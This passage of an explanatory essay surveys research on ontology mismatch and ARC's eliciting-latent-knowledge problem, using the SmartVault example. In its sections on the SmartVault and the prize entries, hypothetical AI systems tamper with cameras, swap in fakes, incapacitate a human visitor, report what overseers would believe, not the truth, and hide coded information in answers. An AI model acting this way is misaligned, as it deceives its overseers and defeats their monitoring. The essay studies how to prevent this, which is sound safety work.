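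In the discussion under the essay, a commenter suggests that a sentence of plain English would be enough to pick out the right variables, because a very capable system would understand what people mean. Wentworth answers that the variables may well exist inside the system, but its developers have to know which ones they are before they can base a training signal on them. A system trained to get a button pressed might understand perfectly that its user wants a safe fusion generator, and still hand over a design whose side effects the user will notice only after pressing the button. The commenter would rather call this a problem of motivation. Either way, developers can have evidence that a system has a concept without knowing how to find the concept or make it the system's goal.

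According to another reply, probably no general matching procedure could settle the question, because people also have views about how their values should carry over to a new picture of the world. Someone who stops believing in ghosts may want to drop the goal, or look after the living relatives instead. Wentworth accepts this for concepts that match nothing, but expects relatively few such cases.

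Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied the same kind of change in smaller steps. *Technical model refinement formalism* represents a model by a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for cases where a goal stated in the features of one imperfect model becomes ambiguous in the next. *"Generalised" models* lists as examples both the successive theories of gases and moral rules such as "honour is vital".

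The ideal gas law describes every gas by its pressure, volume and temperature. Van der Waals's later equation has constants that differ from gas to gas, so the category "a litre of gas at normal temperature and pressure" splits into a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on. Suppose someone tells a system to keep a room full of gas at normal pressure. Under the ideal gas law, pure nitrogen satisfies the instruction as well as air does, but no one noticed the ambiguity because the room had always contained air.

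Armstrong would have the system deal with each split as it comes, and treat it as a reason to be cautious or to ask. He doesn't think anyone needs a definition of honour that works in every possible universe. This is a more modest aim than de Blanc's, and it fits how people revise their own concepts. But the system must be able to tell when one of its categories has split, which is easy if the features are on a list and much harder if they are spread over the weights of a neural network.

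### Why two models might share a concept

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth has done most to develop, the AI's categories will often match ours, contrary to what we have assumed so far. The idea is that the structure of the world makes some concepts useful to almost anything that has to predict it, so very different minds would end up with them. The concept of a tree is probably one of these.

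Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, note that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. That would be impossible if a baby had to choose among all conceivable meanings, so it must rule out most of them before it hears the word. But logic doesn't guarantee that two agents will share concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about when an agent can still be sure that another agent's model contains one of its own concepts.

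Alice and Bob each have a model of two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and each uses a latent variable to explain them. The theorem has three conditions:

- Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂.
- Each agent's latent variable fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂, so that someone who knew its value would learn nothing about one of them by looking at the other. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation.
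- Either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out the value of Alice's latent variable. They call this redundancy.

If all three hold, Alice's variable is a function of Bob's, so anyone who knew his could compute hers. A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is called a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Thermometers in two distant regions give the same reading, and once we know the temperature, the positions of the molecules in one region don't help us predict those in the other.

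Bob's variable explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so it must capture everything they have in common. Alice's variable is part of this, because it can be worked out from either one alone. Bob's variable therefore determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ trivially explains its own connection with X₂. So a guarantee that covers every choice Bob could make requires Alice's variable to be computable from X₁ alone and, by the same reasoning, from X₂ alone.

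Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. If Alice's variable satisfies redundancy up to an error of ε_red bits, and Bob's satisfies mediation up to ε_med, then Bob's variable leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about hers. (A yes-or-no question with equally likely answers has one bit of uncertainty.) In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. Seeing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty, on average, about the majority in the other, so knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

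To apply the theorem to the vault, suppose X₁ and X₂ are camera images taken an hour apart, every image shows a diamond, and 5 per cent of the stones are perfect fakes. The uncertainty about whether the stone is real is then 0.29 bits, and an image removes none of it. The bound comes to 0.57 bits, which is more than the total uncertainty, so the theorem guarantees nothing. "Something that looks like a diamond is on the pedestal" easily passes the theorem's test, and "the stone is a real diamond" would pass too if X₁ and X₂ were two laboratory tests that each expose the fakes. Which concepts are natural thus depends on what the two agents observe. An AI system that has learned about gemstones from many sources may well have the concept of a real diamond, even though it could not have learned it from vault cameras.

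The theorem requires the agents to make the same predictions, which is awkward because people want the AI for situations where it predicts better than they do. But they only have to agree about X₁ and X₂. The agents could fix the meaning of a concept in ordinary situations that both understand, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that the match still holds in a situation that only the AI understands. Wentworth and Lorell note that natural latents don't always exist. It is hard, for example, to think of two separate bodies of evidence that would each settle whether a paper is good philosophy. Even where a translation exists, the theorem doesn't provide a way to find it, and Wentworth and Lorell leave the agents with the "hard work of figuring out which words refer to natural latents".

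### Do neural networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell base their optimism partly on *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). In that paper, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that neural networks come to represent the world in the same way as they grow larger and learn from more data, even if some learn from text and others from pictures. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation, and gives similar lists to inputs it treats as similar. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. For each item, they found the ten others with the closest representations in the same model, its nearest neighbours. They then scored pairs of models by the average share of neighbours the two had in common. Better language models had higher scores, which Huh and colleagues took as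 a sign of convergence.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with much larger collections. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama, the score on the 1,024 pairs was 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. When the models could choose neighbours from 15 million pairs, the score fell to 0.008. A small collection may contain only a few cars, so both models pick the same ones. In a large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make.

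Matching a fixed number of neighbours gets harder as the collection grows, so some fall in agreement is expected. The fall is still informative, because pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, kept agreeing when Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection in the same way. Agreement between pictures and text also held up when they let the neighbourhood grow with the collection, at 1 per cent of its size. They conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. More detailed captions did not close the gap, and the advantage of stronger language models levelled off among recent ones.

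Some of the earlier evidence for convergence was an artifact of how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks score higher on several common measures of similarity even when their representations are unrelated. One reason is that larger networks represent each input as a longer list of numbers, and longer lists produce more accidental similarity. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each offer 144 chances of a lucky match, and two with 40 layers offer 1,600. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions, repeated the comparison many times, and counted only similarity above the level this produced.

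After the correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared in measures that compare the overall arrangement of the data. Different models still placed the same items near each other, but not at the same distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. But with ten neighbours in a collection of about a thousand, "local" still means roughly "in the same category". Koepke and colleagues therefore think that the local agreement that survived the correction and the global agreement that vanished both reflect the same coarse overlap. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between local and global results is hard to interpret. Koepke and colleagues also cite two 2025 studies, by Smith and colleagues and by Kumar and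 colleagues, in which networks behaved alike although their internal representations did not match.

The case for carrying concepts over is stronger between networks that learn the same task. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Roeder and colleagues on models that make predictions through a final linear layer. Their representations are determined up to an invertible linear map, which can rotate and stretch the lists of numbers but can't merge different lists into one. If a developer has located a concept as a direction in one such model, and can match it with a second model on shared inputs, she can carry the direction over to the second. She still has to find the direction in the first model, and the result doesn't apply to human brains, which aren't models of this kind.

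### From shared representations to one human concept

Suppose the strong form of the hypothesis were true and all large networks ended up with the same representation. If people's concepts followed the same pattern, the vault's owner would know that her concept of a diamond was probably somewhere in the network, but not where. She could look for it with labelled examples, but they would fit "people would say there is a diamond" just as well, as in Demski's bridge example. A good model of a world with people in it presumably represents both concepts. Convergence might even make the confusion more reliable, because every network would contain the same two candidates.

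Average scores are weak evidence about any one concept. If a distinction matters for only one input in a thousand, two models could differ on it completely and the average would barely change. The distinctions that matter most for the vault are also fine ones. A real diamond and a good fake belong to the same broad category, and Koepke and colleagues found that text and image models differ within such categories. A low score doesn't show that a concept is missing either, since two models can arrange gemstones differently and both distinguish the real ones from the fakes.

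The networks in these studies also learned from photographs people took and sentences people wrote, so they may agree on cars and dogs partly because people chose to photograph and describe them. AlphaZero is a better test of what a system learns without human examples, since it never saw a human game of chess.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked in AlphaZero's network for concepts that human players lack. They searched for directions in its representation that separate the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a concept only if another network could learn it from examples and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and tried again on new positions. All four did better on the new positions.

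The study had only four players, and some of their gain may have come from getting used to the task. Still, it suggests that a system can develop concepts outside human practice and that experts can learn at least some of them, so a difference between two ontologies need not be permanent. It is weaker evidence of how many of AlphaZero's concepts humans cannot learn, because the selection favoured concepts that are easy to teach. The grandmasters also learned a concept that the machine already had, and Schut and colleagues could check their answers against AlphaZero's moves. The vault's owner has the opposite task of finding her own concept inside the machine, and she has no answers to check against in the cases that worry her.

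## How does the report on eliciting latent knowledge set out the problem?

Christiano and colleagues treat the vault owner's problem as a question about training. One network already has information about what is happening in the vault, and a developer wants to train an addition to it that will report this information to the owner. Their example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond with a huge number of sensors and actuators (locks, motors and other parts that a computer can move). The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them for her.

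The core of this system is the predictor, which takes video from the camera and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera would show if the system carried out those actions. People watch these forecasts and rate the outcomes, and a reward model learns from their ratings. A search procedure then compares many sequences of actions and picks the one whose forecast gets the best predicted rating. Because the search relies on forecasts, it can pick a trick that the system has never tried, as long as the predictor correctly forecasts what the camera would show.

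The owner can follow some plans, but many are far too complicated for her to understand. Such a plan might leave a convincing fake on the pedestal and the real diamond in a robber's pack. The forecast would still show a diamond, so people would rate the forecast highly, and the search would not favor a plan that keeps the real diamond safe over this one.

Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them. They think it would be needlessly dangerous if the owner had to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from her own security system. A person who visits the vault and writes a report is also a kind of sensor, and in the worst case they consider, the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself.

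### What the predictor knows

Suppose a plan puts a screen in front of the camera halfway through a robbery, and the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor could hardly have made this forecast without also predicting that the camera would stop showing the room. If the people who rate the forecast could extract this fact from the predictor, they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

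"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes the predictor as first working out what is happening and then turning the result into a video. The reporter is an added output that uses the results of the first step to answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" When the Alignment Research Center later invited outside proposals, it limited the goal to questions whose right answer is "unambiguous and known by the model".

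Nobody has a formal definition of what a neural network knows, and Christiano and colleagues don't expect one before someone solves the problem. They offer seven informal criteria instead. In the example of the screen, suppose the reporter says that the camera is showing the room. The criteria for saying that the AI knew better are then:

1. The question is about a definite fact in the world, and its meaning is clear both here and in the relevant training examples.
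2. The reporter's answer is very different from the better one. "Yes" and "no" meet this condition, but two close estimates of the same quantity would not.
3. The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand. They know, for instance, that a screen can hide an empty pedestal.
4. The AI understands how people use the words, well enough to predict what they would say about imaginary cases, and it answers correctly when they can work out the truth themselves.
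5. The fact matters to the task on which the AI was trained, because the best forecast depends on it.
6. Some feature of the AI's computation reliably tracks the fact, and its forecasts are better as a result.
7. In this particular case, the forecast is much more accurate than it would have been if the reporter's answer were true, and the feature in point 6 is the reason.

The screen meets the last condition, because a camera that really showed the room would have shown an empty pedestal, and the forecast of a diamond would have been wrong. A flawless copy is a less clear case when the question is whether the diamond is in the room. The video would look the same if the diamond had stayed, so on a plain reading the forecast does equally well either way. Christiano and colleagues still count the copy as a clear case of knowledge, provided the system forecasts a diamond on camera because it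 is going to put a copy there. They don't claim that every case of knowledge meets all seven conditions, and they rely on human judgement when the criteria leave doubt.

The sixth condition also excludes lucky forecasts. A predictor that had learned only that this camera nearly always shows a diamond would forecast the video correctly, but it would contain no information about the screen. A reporter attached to it would be wrong because that information was missing, which is a different problem from the one Christiano and colleagues want to solve.

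### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to ask it only questions that people can answer with confidence. For example, developers could let a weak AI system operate the vault, because people would understand everything it does. It might sometimes tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that everyone would notice. The developers would hope that a reporter trained on these easy cases also answers correctly in hard ones. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already understands the scene and the reporter only has to put that understanding into words.

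To find out what could go wrong, they assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net. This is a diagram of variables, or nodes, with an arrow from each node to the ones that depend on it directly. "Diamond on the pedestal" and "screen in front of the lens" would both have arrows to "camera shows a diamond". Each node has a probability for each of its values, given the values of its parents (the nodes with arrows to it). The probability of a complete set of values is the product of these:

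$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

Inference means fixing the values that are known and calculating probabilities for the rest. Generating effects from causes in such a net is easy, but working back from an observation to its likely causes can be very hard.

The predictor takes the first part of the video and the actions as given, infers the other nodes in its Bayes net, and uses them to forecast the rest of the video. The people who label the training examples have their own Bayes net with different nodes. They see the actions and the whole video, infer what happened, and use the relevant nodes to answer each question.

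The owner wants the reporter to be the direct translator, which calculates the values of the human nodes from the predictor's nodes and uses them to answer questions. Suppose the predictor has one node for every position (x, y, z) in space, recording what is there, while the owner has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "out of the country". The translator searches the positions until it finds the diamond, then checks which value of the owner's node covers those coordinates. If the diamond is 2,000 kilometres away, the translator sets the owner's node to "out of the country", whatever the camera shows.

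She has to worry about the human simulator. This reporter takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, then runs the *human* Bayes net on them to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. The table below compares the two reporters' answers to the question "Is the diamond on the pedestal?"

| What happens | Can training include it? | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
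|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries the diamond out in view of the camera | Yes | No | No | No |
| Someone tapes a crooked photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | Yes | No | No | No |
| A complicated plan swaps the diamond for a fake that no viewer could detect | No | No | No | Yes |

Both reporters answer correctly in every case that people can label, so they get the same score in training. If training produces the simulator, the search will again select plans that fool people, because the simulator's answers will match what the video appears to show.

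Mistakes in the labels would favour the simulator, as in Demski's bridge example, because the simulator reproduces them and the translator doesn't. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside, although Yudkowsky had put more weight on it. They think developers could make such mistakes rare, for instance by penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is clearly better, or by having an AI critic point out what the person may have overlooked. A training method that favoured the translator when the labels were perfect could also tolerate a few errors. If the reporter needed 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be acceptable. But perfect labels alone would only make the two reporters' scores equal.

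### Translation in the Game of Life

Translation looks easy in the location example, partly because the predictor has an entry for "diamond" and the reporter only has to sort coordinates. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues work through a case where the predictor's model has no entries for objects.

The report uses the example of John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead. Suppose this grid is the whole universe, and the people in it see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 and know nothing about individual cells. From changes in these totals, they have learned to recognise a few types of object, such as a still one of size 4 and one of size 5 that moves diagonally.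 They also have rough laws for how objects behave, such as that colliding objects turn into an "active" region, which then sends out a size-5 object on 2 per cent of steps.

The predictor has learned the true rules. It considers possible histories w of the whole grid, discards those that conflict with the totals seen so far, and gives each remaining history a probability p(w). What people know as the size-5 object is a particular pattern of five live cells, which players of the game call a glider. Asked how likely it is that there is a glider at a certain place and time, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of the histories that have this pattern there:

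$$\sum_w p(w)\,\mathbf{1}[w \text{ has the glider pattern there}]$$

The symbol **1** stands for 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. The human simulator reduces each history to the totals O(w) that people would see, and averages the probability P_H that they would then give to a glider:

$$\sum_w p(w)\,P_H(\text{glider there} \mid O(w))$$

Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.2 to histories with a glider at that spot and 0.8 to histories in which some other group of cells produces the same totals. If people who see those totals would be 99 per cent sure of a glider, the translator answers 0.20 and the simulator answers 0.99. Anyone who has seen the cells can write down the correct translation, but the people in this universe have never seen them, so they can't check a reporter's answer against the pattern. The translator also may not be the simpler program.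 It has to store the full pattern of cells for every kind of object, while the simulator needs only the people's rough laws, and for very large objects the patterns could take more room than the laws.

A real predictor would not reason as neatly as a Bayes net. It would probably mix rules of thumb, separate models for different situations and methods nobody has a name for. Christiano and colleagues accept this but think failures in a Bayes net are still relevant to neural networks. They argue that a sound training method should work for simple predictors too, since nothing about a Bayes net forces a reporter to give wrong answers. They also expect messy systems to do some of their reasoning in a similar way, and they found similar counterexamples in the other simple models they tried. They doubt that messiness would make a truthful reporter easier to train.

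This reply is convincing against anyone who claims a general solution, but less so against the view that real networks have some helpful regularity that Bayes nets lack. For example, real networks might store facts about objects in a form that training can easily pick out. Only experiments on real networks could settle whether such a regularity exists.

Even in simple cases, Christiano and colleagues can't say in general what the translating functions should be, or why they should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor and the person both make good forecasts because their models correspond to the same reality. A translation would go from the predictor's model to reality, and from there to the person's model. In the Game of Life we can follow both steps because someone has told us what the reality is.

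### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues describe their way of working as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a method for training the reporter, and the breaker describes a test case in which the method might fail. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder can then ask for details and try to show that the scenario contradicts itself or that training would avoid the bad reporter. If this fails, the builder has to propose a new method.

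The breaker's scenario must be logically consistent and physically possible, but it can be unlikely. The reporter's failure must be beyond dispute, with the reporter getting a plain fact wrong even though the AI understands the question and knows the answer. Either player may leave steps vague, as mathematicians do in informal proofs, but must make them precise if the other asks.

This standard rules out a method that would work in nearly every real system if someone finds one contrived exception. Christiano and colleagues give two main reasons for insisting on the worst case rather than ranking methods by how much they reduce the risk. They fear that methods suited to human-level systems could fail soon after systems surpass people, with little warning and little time to find replacements. They also find the worst case convenient to work on, because researchers can test many methods on paper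 in the time it takes to run one experiment, and can study failures that present models are too weak to exhibit.

The fear of a sudden breakdown is a reason to care about systems far more capable than today's, but not a reason to require that a method work for every possible predictor. A counterexample shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but it is very weak evidence of how often the method would fail. Christiano and colleagues still see some use for methods that have counterexamples. If they had a powerful system and little time to prepare, they would train many different reporters and distrust any plan for which even one of them reported tampering.

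They also thought the worst case might be solvable, and in the 2021 report Christiano put the chance at perhaps 50 per cent. ARC then ran a contest for new ideas, which ended in February 2022. According to Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes totalling $274,000. That April, Xu wrote that the team had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not hit a fundamental obstacle, and put the chance of a full worst-case solution at maybe one in three.

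Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that the set-up leaves out the hardest case. In a passage Astral Codex Ten quotes, he points out that the set-up relies on gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which improves a network through many small changes to its parameters. He expects that a system's abilities will at some point grow in another way, as human technology grew through culture rather than genetic change. The system might then invent concepts that the reporter can't interpret, at the time when the reporter's answers matter most.

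Christiano and colleagues had partly anticipated Soares's complaint. In an appendix, they discuss predictors that do their own learning or planning while they run, and suggest applying the same solution again to whatever the predictor has learned. They postponed this work until they could handle the simpler case of matching two fixed models, and said they didn't know whether that case made up 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty or 5 per cent. So the complaint is largely about how much solving the simpler case would help, and it doesn't make that case easier to solve.

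### Labels from people who know more

In the easy-question method, every label is the judgement of someone who saw the video and the list of actions, so no reporter can score better than one that imitates such a person. The direct translator would score better than this imitator if developers could correctly label cases that fool the viewer. Christiano and colleagues discuss three ways to get such labels.

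A trusted person could operate the vault herself, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that people could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. The viewer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and decides that the camera is fine. A reporter that simulates this viewer gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

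But the viewer would have understood the trick if the operator had explained it, so a better simulator can account for it by simulating a viewer who looks for all hundred weaknesses. Its answers match the operator's whenever the predictor has detected her trick. When the predictor has missed it, the direct translator gives the wrong answer too, so training on the labels no longer favours the translator. The two give different answers only later, when the system finds a trick that relies on something missing from the human model. Christiano and colleagues imagine one that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless, through a property of transistors that people don't know about.

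The natural response is to teach people more. AI assistants could help them run experiments, test hypotheses and learn about transistors, so that the operator could set harder traps. But the assistants might themselves mislead people. Proposals such as debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and iterated amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with the help of AI assistants, are meant to prevent this by breaking a task into pieces small enough for people to check. Christiano and colleagues assume that some such method works and that the assistants honestly describe what they find.

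Christiano and colleagues still see a problem with how much computation this would take. The predictor gets its knowledge from gradient descent, which keeps whatever improves the forecasts, whether or not anyone can understand it. A future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a system that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. The researchers want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the vault system without a reporter, because otherwise some developers would have an incentive to skip it. Within that limit, the assistants may be unable to teach people everything the predictor has learned. The bad reporter then simulates the best-informed people the assistants can produce within the limit, and it fails on tricks that even those people couldn't detect.

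This counterexample rests on a guess that gradient descent can learn some things that people with assistants couldn't learn using similar resources. Christiano and colleagues admit that a builder could defeat the counterexample by showing that this guess is wrong, but they don't see how to show it. Grandmasters did learn some of AlphaZero's more teachable concepts, which slightly supports the builder's case.

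If gradient descent is the better way to learn about the world, people could let it improve their own model. In a method called imitative generalization, a search considers possible changes m to the way people model the world. It looks for the change that would allow them to make the best predictions, with a penalty for changes they find implausible. For situations x with known outcomes y, it roughly maximises

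$$\log P_H(m) + \sum_{(x,\,y)} \log P_H(y \mid x, m)$$

Here P_H(m) is how plausible people find the change beforehand, and P_H(y | x, m) is the probability they would give to the actual outcome if they adopted it. There are too many candidates to ask people about each one, so a network learns to predict their answers. People then use the selected model to operate the vault and label the results. If the method works as intended, the compute that would have trained the predictor instead gives people an equally good model, and no trick should depend on knowledge that only the predictor has.

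### A best model without a diamond

Imitative generalization is supposed to add to what people know while leaving their old concepts intact. For example, they would learn how transistors behave and still have nodes for "diamond" and "robber". But the search mostly rewards accurate predictions, and the most accurate model may have no such nodes. It may also keep the nodes' names but change what they stand for, which is worse if nobody notices. People would then have a model that predicts the video very well, and they could label what the camera shows, but they could not use the model to tell whether the diamond is in the vault.

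This ontology mismatch could take several forms. The AI's model might be more fine-grained than ours and describe only atoms or fields. Christiano and colleagues use such cases as examples but don't think them very likely, and they suspect that people could translate between the two models fairly easily. Or the AI's model might work at a higher level and forecast the long-term future from principles of sociology that never mention an individual person's beliefs. They worry most about a messy model that is neither higher nor lower than ours, with parts that people wouldn't recognise as abstractions. They offer modest evidence for this worry, noting that researchers could recognise some of the computations inside the large language models of 2021 but could not recognise many others. They add that these models may still use mostly human concepts.

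A model can know where the diamond is without having a node for "diamond". The sixth criterion for knowledge requires some feature of the computation to track the diamond, but this feature can be a complicated function of thousands of nodes. Similarly, no single cell in the Game of Life stands for a glider, but the cells together determine whether there is one. The predictor can therefore be very strange, as long as its computation still tracks the diamond.

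People might be able to find the right function by studying the model. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it. Discovering the simulation's rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. But if we could see ourselves walking around in a video of the simulation, we might work out within a few years which parts of the code represent people and chairs, and the right answer might then be obvious.

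Christiano and colleagues are not satisfied with this hope, because they want to explain how people would recognise the right correspondence in any model. Until someone can explain this, developers have to search for a reporter that fits the labelled examples, and they may again find one that simulates the best-informed people available. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data alone will not be enough, and they turn to penalising the reporter for how it computes its answers.

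## Can training be made to prefer translation to imitation?

Since the direct translator and the human simulator tie on every example that people can label, Christiano and colleagues add a penalty that depends on how a reporter arrives at its answers. Training then looks for the reporter with the smallest value of

$$J = L + \lambda R$$

Here L is the loss, which measures errors on the labelled questions. R is the penalty, and the positive number λ sets how much it counts. AlphaZero's training formula has a term of this kind, which keeps the network's parameters small. If the labels contain no mistakes, the two reporters have the same L, so the one with the lower R has the lower total for any λ. The problem is to find an R that is reliably lower for the translator.

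### Simpler or faster reporters

The simulator must contain the whole human model, including every concept, the relations between them and a procedure for drawing conclusions. The translator needs only a definition of each concept in terms of the predictor's nodes, which seems much shorter, so a penalty on complexity should favour the translator. Its advantage looks even larger if developers train a separate reporter for a single question, because the simulator needs most of the human model to answer even one.

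But the simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, while the translator's increases as the predictor's model gets larger and less like ours. In the invented example below, both reporters have a loss of 0.10 and λ is 0.01.

| What the predictor reasons about | Complexity of translator | Complexity of simulator | J for translator | J for simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 10 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
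| Molecules | 25 | 40 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Fields | 90 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With the largest predictor, training selects the simulator, even though the human model and the labels haven't changed. The same reversal can happen in the Game of Life once objects contain enough cells. Christiano and colleagues concede that there can't be ever more layers of physics, since the physical world has finite complexity. But they add that existing networks already look complicated enough inside to make translation complicated.

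The simulator might also be easier to implement than the table suggests, because a predictor that forecasts videos of people must already model people, and a reporter could reuse that model. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this possibility aside, because preventing the reuse would not stop a reporter from building its own model of people.

A penalty on computation time looks more promising. To answer a question, the simulator has to work out what a viewer would conclude from the whole video, whereas the translator can use conclusions that the predictor has already reached. But if the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, the translator may have to read a great many of them for each answer. If inference in the human model is easy, the simulator's computation time stays the same however large the predictor gets.

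Inference in the human model is sometimes hard. For example, someone who sees an encrypted message on camera would have to break the code to infer the original text. But the simulator only has to do well on the training questions, and if the predictor can't decrypt a message, the translator can't report the original text either. Developers would need training questions that require hard inference, which the predictor has already done and the simulator would have to repeat. They would also have to make sure that no other shortcut saved the simulator as much time. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that such a dataset exists, and they find this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones.

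### What the reporter reads

The predictor computes the predicted video last. The simulator needs that video, but the translator needs only the earlier results about the diamond. Developers could let the reporter choose which intermediate results to read and penalize it for all the computation needed to produce them. They would also penalize the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the inputs and repeat the predictor's computation itself.

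Suppose a thief puts up a screen, takes the diamond and leaves, and hours later the screen rips. The translator can answer "no" once the predictor has predicted the theft, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has predicted whether the camera will reveal it.

In the counterexample, a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then steals the diamond only if he can do so undetected. After the tampering, the predictor hasn't yet computed whether he will steal the diamond, but it has already computed that viewers will believe the diamond is safe. A bad reporter can answer "yes" as soon as the predictor has established either that the diamond will be there or that people will believe it is, which is before the translator has enough information to answer. If this shortcut ever saves time on a training example, the penalty favours the bad reporter.

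Another penalty, suggested by Christiano and colleagues, grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors for which a reporter gives plausible answers. A translator is specific to one predictor. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether node 38 equals node 187, which would be meaningless in a different predictor. The simulator reads only the video and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way and would receive a larger penalty.

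A simulator can avoid this penalty by storing a description of the intended predictor and outputting nonsense when attached to any other, so that it works with exactly one predictor. The description makes the simulator more complex, which would help the translator if the predictor needed a long description. But a predictor that simulates physics could have a short one, even with a huge number of nodes, because the nodes could all obey a few short laws. If the description adds 10 units, the simulator's complexity in the table rises from 40 to 50, still well below the translator's 90 in the last row. Christiano and colleagues think that reporters are typically much less complex than predictors, and they see significant promise in the penalty for those cases.

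Developers could also compare a reporter's answers across runs. For example, two runs might have nearly identical actions and videos, except that the edge of a photograph is visible in only one. A reporter looks suspicious if its answers indicate tampering in that run but not in the other. The simulator handles each run separately, so nothing in it prevents such patterns. If developers choose the runs to compare at random, a bad reporter has to stay consistent across an enormous number of possible comparisons, and answering honestly might require the least computation.

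Christiano and colleagues suspect that some dishonest strategy would still pass every such check, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. The strategy might also need little computation, because the checks depend mostly on the human model and so need not get harder to pass as the predictor grows. They describe this argument as "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check could still give the translator a large advantage.

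At first they thought the core of the problem was to find any objective at all that favours the translator. After working through these penalties, they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty. Christiano put the odds of a worst-case solution at about even, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent.

### What the prize entries added

The contest that followed was hard to win with an old idea. *Prizes for ELK proposals* required an entry to work even in a world with all the awkward features that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already described, or to explain why some of them were impossible. *ELK prize results* reports that most entries took approaches ARC had also considered. Prizes ranged from $5,000 to $20,000, and the $274,000 total also included 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

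The largest group of winners proposed rewarding the reporter for being useful to another AI system, such as one that has to guess the predictor's internal state. The translator's answers contain information about hidden events, so they should help more than the simulator's. But a reporter could pass on the same information in code, through its choice of words. Entrants tried to prevent this by limiting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. ARC replied that a simulator could still hide a code in its answers to questions the video doesn't settle, which often include whether someone has tampered with the camera.

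Sam Marks suggested penalising a model if its answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. A robber might put up a screen in one second, then try again in half a second, then in a quarter, until the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The world and the translator's answers both change little between attempts. The simulator reports a theft each time until the screen goes up too fast to see, then suddenly reports that the diamond is safe. To penalise this, developers need to measure how much the world has changed, and the obvious measure is the change in the predictor's internal state. But if the predictor stores information as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes its state and greatly changes what that state represents.

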